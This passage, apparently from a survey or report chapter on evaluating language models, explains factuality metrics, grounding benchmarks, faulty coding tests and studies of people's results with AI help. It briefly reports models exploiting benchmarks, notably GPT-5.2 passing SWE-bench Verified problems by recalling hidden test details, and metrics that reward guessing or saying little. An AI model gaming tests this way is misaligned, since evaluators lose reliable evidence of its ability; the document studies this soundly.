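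Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed most on the texts that divided people, and they recommend using these disagreements to choose which texts people should review. For factual errors, this could help experts spend their scarce time on doubtful claims, but it would miss any falsehood that no model flags. Models from different companies may not be independent enough to prevent this. Wu and Aji measured a kappa of 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, far higher than either model's agreement with people, and both models preferred longer answers.

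## Checking the facts directly

Crowd workers and model judges both rate an answer as a whole. A more direct approach is to list its claims, look up each one and count how many are correct. This takes far more work than voting, but a confident tone or tidy layout cannot raise the score.

### From an answer to a percentage

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method. It splits each answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. Whole sentences are too coarse for this because they can mix supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences were mixed in this way.

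If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in answer $y$, and $C$ is the source, the answer's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines to answer do not count.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine, and died in Paris in 1934." With Wikipedia as the source, a checker would label the claims like this:

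| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| She was a physicist | Yes |
| She was a chemist | Yes |
| She was born in Warsaw | Yes |
| She was born in 1867 | Yes |
| She won a Nobel Prize in physics | Yes |
| She won a Nobel Prize in medicine | No (her second was in chemistry) |
| She died in Paris | No (she died in the French Alps) |
| She died in 1934 | Yes |

Six of the eight claims are supported, so the answer scores 75%. A rater who could only mark the whole answer true or false would have to mark it false, the same as an answer with eight false claims.

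Min and colleagues hired freelancers to do this for biographies of 183 people, using English Wikipedia as the source, at about $4 a biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Scores fell sharply for obscure people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and all three systems made more errors later in their answers.

These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy. Annotators could label a fact irrelevant to the request, and the published scores match a calculation that counts irrelevant facts against the model. If those facts were excluded, Perplexity AI's score would be about 85% and ChatGPT's about 65%. Unsupported facts also aren't always false. Of 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity AI that the researchers examined, only 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned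 them if they were true, five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

Perplexity AI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was accurate. Voters in Search Arena who rewarded citations without checking them were therefore relying on weak evidence of accuracy.

### Why precision rewards saying little

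FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Precision favours very short answers, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they used a measure of this kind as a training reward. An answer that says only "Marie Curie was a physicist" scores 100%. A model can also improve its average by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend reporting the share of declined prompts and the number of facts per answer alongside the score. In a larger automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 declined fewer requests and wrote 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37.

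Wei, Yang and colleagues combined precision and detail in a single number in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their benchmark, LongFact, consists of 2,280 questions on 38 topics, which GPT-4 wrote, according to The Decoder. For an answer with $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims, they calculate

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

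and set the score to zero if no claim is supported. $R_K$ stands in for recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in an open-ended answer, so the evaluator chooses a number $K$ of supported claims that a reader would want. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes $K$ in just this way.

Take a short answer with 10 supported claims and no errors, and a long one with 60 supported claims and 12 errors:

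| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 83% |
| $F_1@K$ with $K = 64$ | 27% | 88% |
| $F_1@K$ with $K = 10$ | 100% | 91% |

The choice of $K$ determines which answer scores higher. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets $K$ for each subject area to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but an answer's score then depends on how many claims the other models made.

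In Wei and colleagues' results on LongFact, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but its $F_1@64$ was only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. A single answer with Haiku's two scores would contain about 39 supported claims.

$F_1@K$ can also penalise errors too lightly. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example of an answer with a precision of 0.43 and an $F_1@K$ of 0.57 when $K$ is 7, which is consistent with 6 supported claims out of 14. An answer with two claims, both true, would score only 0.44. The first answer scores higher even though more than half of its claims are unsupported. That may be acceptable for a reader who will check every claim, but not for one who will act on the answer.

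Asking a model for more detail usually brings more errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has five times as many claims but nearly nine times as many unsupported ones. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. Early errors did not seem to cause later ones, since precision in the rest of a biography hardly changed when the researchers made its first sentence false.

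### How far to trust an automatic checker

At $4 an answer, human checking is too expensive for routine use, so most evaluators use a language model. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether they support each fact. They report an error of less than 2%, but no single version of the checker came within two points of the true score for all three systems. The error is also measured on a system's overall score, so facts wrongly marked as supported cancel out facts wrongly marked as unsupported. Labelling every fact in ChatGPT's biographies at random would give an estimate of 50%, only 8.3 points from the true score, even though half the labels would be wrong.

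Wei and colleagues' checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google Search instead. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and discards irrelevant ones. It then sends several search queries for each remaining claim and checks whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts, was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements, and cost about a twentieth as much as human checking.

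The researchers settled those 100 disagreements themselves by looking the claims up on the web. The human labels came from Min and colleagues' freelancers, who had to rely on Wikipedia, so SAFE was right more often partly because it could search more widely. If the sample is representative, SAFE was right on at most 93% of all facts and the freelancers on at most 79%. These are upper limits because SAFE and the freelancers could also have agreed on wrong labels.

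The researchers called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The crowd workers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so "underpaid" is debatable. But he was right that beating them is not the same as beating professional fact-checkers.

Zhao and colleagues independently tested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access labelled each fact, and the majority label served as the reference. SAFE matched it on 84.5% of facts, and the automatic FActScore did so on 70.0%. The researchers' own checker, which searches Google only when it finds no support in Wikipedia, matched it on 89.3%. It took 7 minutes per answer, compared with nearly 29 for SAFE.

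Biographies are an easy case, however. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied research reports written by AI agents that search the literature. On these reports, SAFE was 27.5 percentage points less accurate than the paper's own checker, which reads whole documents instead of search snippets.

Human specialists also struggled. The researchers recruited people with PhD-level expertise, who chose the reports they felt most confident about from their own fields. The claims they checked included hidden test claims with known answers, four with planted errors for every correct one. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly, while rejecting every test claim would have scored 80%. If they accepted every true claim, they caught only about half of the errors.

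The specialists did much better when they had an argument to assess. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with the current label, it had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the test claims had risen to 90.9%. Some of this gain may come from looking at the same claims again. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that critiques help people notice errors, and it suggests that evaluators should let others challenge their reference labels.

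### Questions with one short answer

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by asking questions with a single, short answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 such questions. A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Grading these replies is much easier than checking an essay, but the paper leaves open whether a model that does better on short questions also makes fewer errors in long answers.

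Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025, *SimpleQA Verified*) found wrong reference answers in SimpleQA and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected or dropped doubtful answers and kept 1,000 questions. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. The original grader had marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

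When choosing between similar questions, the researchers preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps the test difficult, but it probably puts those models and closely related ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o and two Claude 4 models did score significantly lower than on the original SimpleQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Google's revised test, with 55.3% of answers correct, though it had also led on OpenAI's original.

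All these results are for models without search. Models with search and other tools score almost perfectly, so SimpleQA Verified measures what a model can recall and is of little use for evaluating products that look things up.

### The cost of a wrong guess

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models keep inventing facts. They want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about scoring.

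The obvious remedy is to deduct $\lambda$ points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 50%, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

Two models on SimpleQA Verified show the effect. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, while Claude Opus 4 declined almost two thirds of them:

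| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Wrong | 62.6% | 16.3% |
| Not attempted | 3.0% | 64.5% |
| Score with no penalty | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 1/3 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −28.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o gave more correct answers than Claude Opus 4, though some may have been guesses, and almost four times as many wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a third of the credit for a right one, Claude Opus 4 scores higher. If the penalty is three times the credit, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. These scores were recalculated after the test, and the models might have answered differently if they had been told about a penalty.

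SimpleQA's own headline score discourages guessing only mildly. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, $c$, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, $c/a$, where $a$ is the share attempted. This simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

One more guess raises this score whenever its chance of being right is above $F_1/2$. GPT-4o scored 34.9%, so any guess with a better than about 17% chance of being right would raise its score. GPT-4o also scored higher on this measure than Claude Opus 4, which scored 28.3%.

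The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong guess in a pub quiz is harmless but a wrong drug dose can do serious harm. A model that declines every question is also useless, so evaluators should publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers and let readers apply their own penalty.

### Documents, memory and search

Users often supply a document and want an answer based on it. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests this with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). Model judges first disqualify answers that don't meet the request, then mark the rest accurate only if every claim agrees with the document or needs no support from it. The disqualification rule closes a loophole similar to the one in FActScore. Without it, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could pass by replying that the company had faced challenges.

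A model that accurately summarises a mistaken report will repeat its mistakes, so a faithful answer can be false. Tests of faithfulness therefore complement tests of knowledge but cannot replace them.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combined an updated version of this test with three others. One asks factual questions without search, one gives every model the same search engine, and one asks about images. Scores on the three text tests varied widely:

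| Model | Supplied document | Questions, no search | Questions, search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Claude 4.5 Opus did badly from memory but outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro when both could search. A ranking based on memory can therefore be a poor guide to a product with search. The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them does not show how much search helped. A newer version is not always more accurate, since GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-5 on all three tests. The leading AI companies have since released newer models, so this table is not a good basis for choosing between current ones.

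Without search, o3 and GPT-5 again show the value of abstaining. GPT-5 got 1.3 percentage points fewer questions right than o3, but it declined to answer 13.3% of them, while o3 declined 1.9%. So GPT-5 answered about 31% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 41% for o3.

The document scores depend on rather unreliable judges. Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates with human verdicts on 320 answers. Their percentages imply these counts for the two judges they chose:

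| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Both judges rejected more good answers than bad ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with people more often but found no errors. A single rejection is weak evidence that the answer contains an error, and averaging over many answers won't correct for a judge that is systematically harsher on one model's writing style.

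### Do factuality rankings and preference rankings disagree?

To answer this properly, researchers would need to collect people's votes on a set of answers and check every claim in the same answers. Published comparisons usually use different prompts for the two measurements, and sometimes different versions of the models.

The clearest reversal is in DeepSeek's development scores, where an intermediate version of R1 beat R1-Zero on AlpacaEval but scored lower on SimpleQA. However, AlpacaEval uses a model judge, so this is not a direct comparison with human votes.

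In other cases, preference tests and FActScore rank two models in the same order but differ on the size of the gap. Both put ChatGPT ahead of Vicuna, whose developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But Min and colleagues estimated that only about 40% of the facts in the smaller Vicuna model's biographies were supported, and found ChatGPT significantly more accurate. It would be a serious mistake to read the 90% figure as meaning that Vicuna was almost as reliable.

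How Vicuna compares with Alpaca, another model of the same size built on LLaMA, also depends on how factuality is measured. Their precision was almost the same, but Vicuna wrote about 51 facts per answer and Alpaca about 17. A measure that rewards detail would put Vicuna well ahead, as would raters who like longer answers. Some apparent disagreements between voters and fact-checkers may therefore be about how much an answer should say.

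### What claim-by-claim scores miss

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. Huang and colleagues avoid this by judging whole sentences in the context of the report, but then one false detail makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If sentences contain 4.4 claims each, and each claim is independently right 90% of the time, only about 63% of sentences will be entirely correct. Scores based on claims are therefore not comparable with scores based on sentences.

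A checker also has to find the right source. In Zhao and colleagues' example, Hackford did direct the film, *The Devil's Advocate*, but the automatic FActScore marked this as unsupported because it checked only the page of an actor, Lanny Flaherty, and not the film's page, which has the information. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had trouble reproducing professional fact-checkers' ratings, but carefully selected evidence helped. Wrongly accepted claims are harder to detect. If a paper supports a claim that later research has overturned, a checker that stops at that paper will accept the claim.

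Some claims matter more than others, but FActScore gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a wrong diagnosis. An evaluator can assign different weights, but must then decide which errors are serious, which is the kind of judgement that counting claims was meant to avoid.

True claims can also mislead when they appear together. Suppose an answer says that doctors gave a new drug to 100 patients and that 90 of them recovered within a week. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out that 90 of 100 patients given a placebo also recovered. A claim-by-claim checker would give the answer full marks, although most readers would conclude that the drug works.

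To detect such omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds one automatically by extracting facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how many of them the answer covers. The list will lack any facts the search misses. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, people wrote the lists and marked which facts were essential. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list. GPT-5's answers were free of contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (64.7% vs. 58.8%), but Gemini's covered the essential facts more often (67.7% vs. 59.9%). Overall, GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Gemini 46.9%.

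Finally, these tests cover only a small part of what people ask. FActScore's main results are about biographies, and the answers in SimpleQA are mostly obscure names, dates and numbers. FACTS Grounding excludes creative writing, mathematics and questions that need expert knowledge. Once a test is public, its questions may also end up in training data. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report that this has happened to TruthfulQA, which also contains wrong reference answers. They instead generate new questions for each evaluation. But new questions of the same kind do not help with requests for a short story, a holiday plan or advice about a difficult colleague, where an answer can be poor without containing any checkable claim.

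## Testing performance on tasks and real outcomes

Many answers contain few claims to check but still have a purpose. A program should run, and advice about a headache should get someone to the right kind of care. To test whether a model's answers serve their purpose, evaluators can give the model a task with a checkable result, or give it to people and measure whether they do better than people without it. A model can do well on the first kind of test and still be little help to the people who use it.

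### Whether tuning helps with new kinds of task

The imitation models of 2023 became good at the sorts of request in their tuning data while their scores on Natural Questions fell. To catch this, a developer can sort the tuning data by kind of task, such as translation, summarising and programming, and leave whole kinds out of training, not just individual prompts. The developer then tests the tuned model and its base model on both groups. Invented results might look like this:

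| Kinds of task | Base model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tuning data | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Held out | 38% | 43% | 5 points |

The base model should get a few worked examples in its prompt. Otherwise, part of the tuned model's gain may only show that it has learned the expected answer format, as in Wang and colleagues' MMLU results.

The held-out kinds of task may be harder to improve on. To check, a developer can train several models, each with a different kind left out, and compare scores on that kind with and without training on it. This takes a lot of computation, since ten kinds need ten extra training runs. The number of kinds matters more than the number of questions when measuring how well a model handles new kinds of task. A thousand questions of three kinds give a precise score but test the model on only three new kinds.

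Outside evaluators rarely know what the tuning data contained. They can write new questions or keep their questions private, but this only stops a model from memorising the answers. Sometimes they can also compare a tuned model with its base model.

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, made this comparison with people using the models, in a framework they call HALIE. They tested OpenAI's base model Davinci and an early instruction-tuned version, TextDavinci, among others. In one experiment, 342 crowd workers took a quiz of multiple-choice MMLU questions and could ask a model for help on half of them. In another, 350 workers spent half an hour on a crossword with a model as their assistant. The table shows the share of questions or clues they got right:

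| Task | With the base model | With the tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 48% | 69% | +21 points |
| Crossword: factual knowledge | 59% | 78% | +19 points |
| Crossword: references to other clues | 29% | 42% | +13 points |
| Crossword: definitions | 50% | 61% | +11 points |
| Crossword: common sense | 55% | 63% | +8 points |
| Crossword: wordplay | 37% | 42% | +5 points |
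| Crossword: phrases | 44% | 47% | +3 points |

Tuning seems to have helped most with factual questions and least with wordplay and phrases. This fits the idea that the gains were largest on familiar kinds of request, since OpenAI's customers presumably ask more factual questions than riddles. The evidence is weak, however, because OpenAI did not publish the tuning data, and each crossword difference has a standard error of 11 to 16 points, so only the quiz result is clear on its own. The quiz figures also exclude questions on which people could have consulted a model but chose not to.

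Tuning also had a drawback. In a third experiment, on everyday conversation, users found 83% of TextDavinci's replies specific to what they had said, compared with 92% of Davinci's. When the researchers sampled five replies to "I have a cat", TextDavinci asked for the cat's name every time.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Automatic checks can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of how well models fix software. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500.

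In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
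| Tests check for features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests loaded a function named "get_annotation". The description did not mention that name, so a correct repair that used a different one failed. Another problem described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked repairs to two other faults.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, so the audit does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty, and it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong programs.

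Some models had information about the problems beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

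The two faults make each other worse because a model that has seen the original repair can meet a test's unstated requirement, while an equally capable model that has not seen it will fail. Higher scores may then reflect better memory of the benchmark instead of better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed. OpenAI also wants more tasks that experts write privately. These are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and the experts may miss faults, as the engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified did. Anyone can prove a fault in a public test by writing a correct program that fails it, whereas a mistaken preference vote is much harder to identify.

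### Perceived and actual help

A model that solves tasks alone may still be hard to work with, so some researchers measure what people achieve with it. This also makes it possible to compare people's opinion of a model with their results. After the crossword experiment, Lee and colleagues asked players to rate their assistant from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Instruction-tuned? | Fluency | Helpfulness | Enjoyment | Correct letters |
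|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | Yes | 3.65 | 3.14 | 2.91 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | Yes (much smaller) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 2.19 | 47% |
| Davinci | No | 2.26 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 55% |
| Jumbo | No | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.66 | 56% |

Players rated TextBabbage above both untuned models on all three qualities but got the fewest letters right with it. When asked who won the 2018 World Cup, it wrongly answered the United States. The difference in accuracy between TextBabbage and the untuned models could be due to chance, but TextDavinci's results show a similar mismatch between ratings and accuracy. Players found TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one, and fewer on another. The researchers suspect that players mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help. Every player had an assistant, so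 the experiment cannot show whether any of the four models was better than none.

TextDavinci ranked first both in the ratings and for accuracy overall, but the ratings matched performance less well for the other three models. In the quiz, people rated Jumbo the least helpful of the four but did slightly better with it than with Davinci or TextBabbage.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, ran a similar comparison with 243 programmers, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to finish as many short tasks as possible. A control group of 39 worked without help, and the others had a model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Besides timing the work, the researchers recorded how often programmers accepted a completion or copied code from the chat:

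| Model | Time per task, compared with no help | Completions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Without AI help, programmers took 400 seconds per task on average. They were faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama, but they used less of its output and liked it less. Many complained that the larger model's completions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat answers took about 10 seconds to arrive, twice as long as those of the other models. These problems seem to have lowered its ratings without slowing people down much overall.

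The abstract's claim that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance is rather strong for this evidence. GPT-3.5 came first in every column, so the mismatch depends on CodeLlama-34b. The difference in accepted completions between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. A more useful measure was whether an accepted completion was still in the program up to a minute later. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 remained more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the times.

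Benchmark scores predicted the direction of gains in programmers' speed better than their size. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7b version, and programmers finished tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but programmers were only 8.3% faster with it, and that difference could be due to chance. The benefit also varied by type of task. With a model's help, people rearranged data in 26.3% less time but took 11.4% longer on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval.

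### Medical advice and the people who ask for it

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a far wider gap between what models can do and what people achieve with them. They worked with doctors to write ten new scenarios about everyday health problems, so the models could not have seen them in training. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four others listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

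The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three models or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or went straight to a trusted site such as that of the National Health Service. The table follows the correct diagnosis from the model to the participant's final answer:

| A relevant condition appears ... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
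|---|---|---|---|
| when the model gets the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| in the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| in the participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. Both groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

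Part of the loss occurred because people did not tell the models enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. Another part occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

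The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without human participants did not predict these results. On medical-exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants. Raters comparing the transcripts could easily have missed the problem too, because they may approve of a conversation that mentions the right condition without knowing that the participant then left it out.

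The study's participants earned £2.25 for reading about imaginary symptoms, whereas people who are really ill know more about how they feel and have a stronger reason to answer questions. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the researchers warn that results may differ for rare ones. But the control group took part in the same artificial setting, so the setting alone does not explain why people using models did worse.

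### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much a model helps with work they know well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers for 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the study found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

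The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would contradict the developers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time.

A trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex programming task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide interval. The engineers probably knew the code less well than METR's developers knew their own projects, which would leave more for a model to contribute. The difference in tools is another possible explanation.

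METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

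The tasks developers hold back from a trial can greatly affect its result. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on 60% of a developer's work and by 50% on the rest, and the developer submits only tasks of the first kind. The trial would measure a saving of 10%, while the true saving would be $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 50 = 26\%$. A fair comparison without the tool becomes harder to find as people come to like the tool more. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI now than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

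Asking people directly avoids this problem, but their impressions may again be mistaken. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ widely, as when a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that they would never have bothered to build without AI.

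METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows a more extreme contrast between staff estimates and benchmark scores. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. The two figures also measure different things. Individual researchers can work much faster without the company speeding up as much, for example if they still have to wait for training runs.

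The choice of outcome matters even when researchers have good records. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI agents that worked alongside developers led to 741% more lines of code and 65% more proposed changes, but only 20% more software releases. The researchers attributed the gap to bottlenecks in the human work that follows coding, so a test that measured only the code written would overstate the benefit.

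### Experts grading professional work

Much professional work has no single correct result, and waiting to see whether a business plan succeeds could take years. OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on experts' judgement. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts in the occupation compare the model's deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with one from a human professional.

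This is still a preference test, but it is better designed than most crowd evaluations. The graders know the field, the tasks come from real work, and the models are compared with a competent human instead of another model. In October 2025 the best models' deliverables were approaching the experts' in quality, and performance was improving roughly linearly over time. Several generations of models have appeared since, so current models probably do better.

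Experts can still miss errors they do not think to check for, as the scientists missed invented citations in answers about their own papers. They also judge the deliverable without using it, so they may not notice that a formula breaks when someone changes the numbers. Patwardhan and colleagues also offer an automated grading service, which is cheaper but has the weaknesses of any model judge.

The public part of the benchmark contains 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation. If a model won half its comparisons, the standard error of its win rate would be about 3 percentage points over all 220 tasks but 22 points over five. The benchmark can therefore measure progress across professional work, but the public tasks are too few to measure how well a model performs in a single occupation such as accounting.

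### What each design costs and can detect

These designs suit different purposes:

| Design | Speed and cost | Coverage | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks, model alone | Fast and cheap once the tasks exist | Many tasks, all with definite results | Lack of ability, and poor generalisation if whole kinds are held out | Whether people can use the model |
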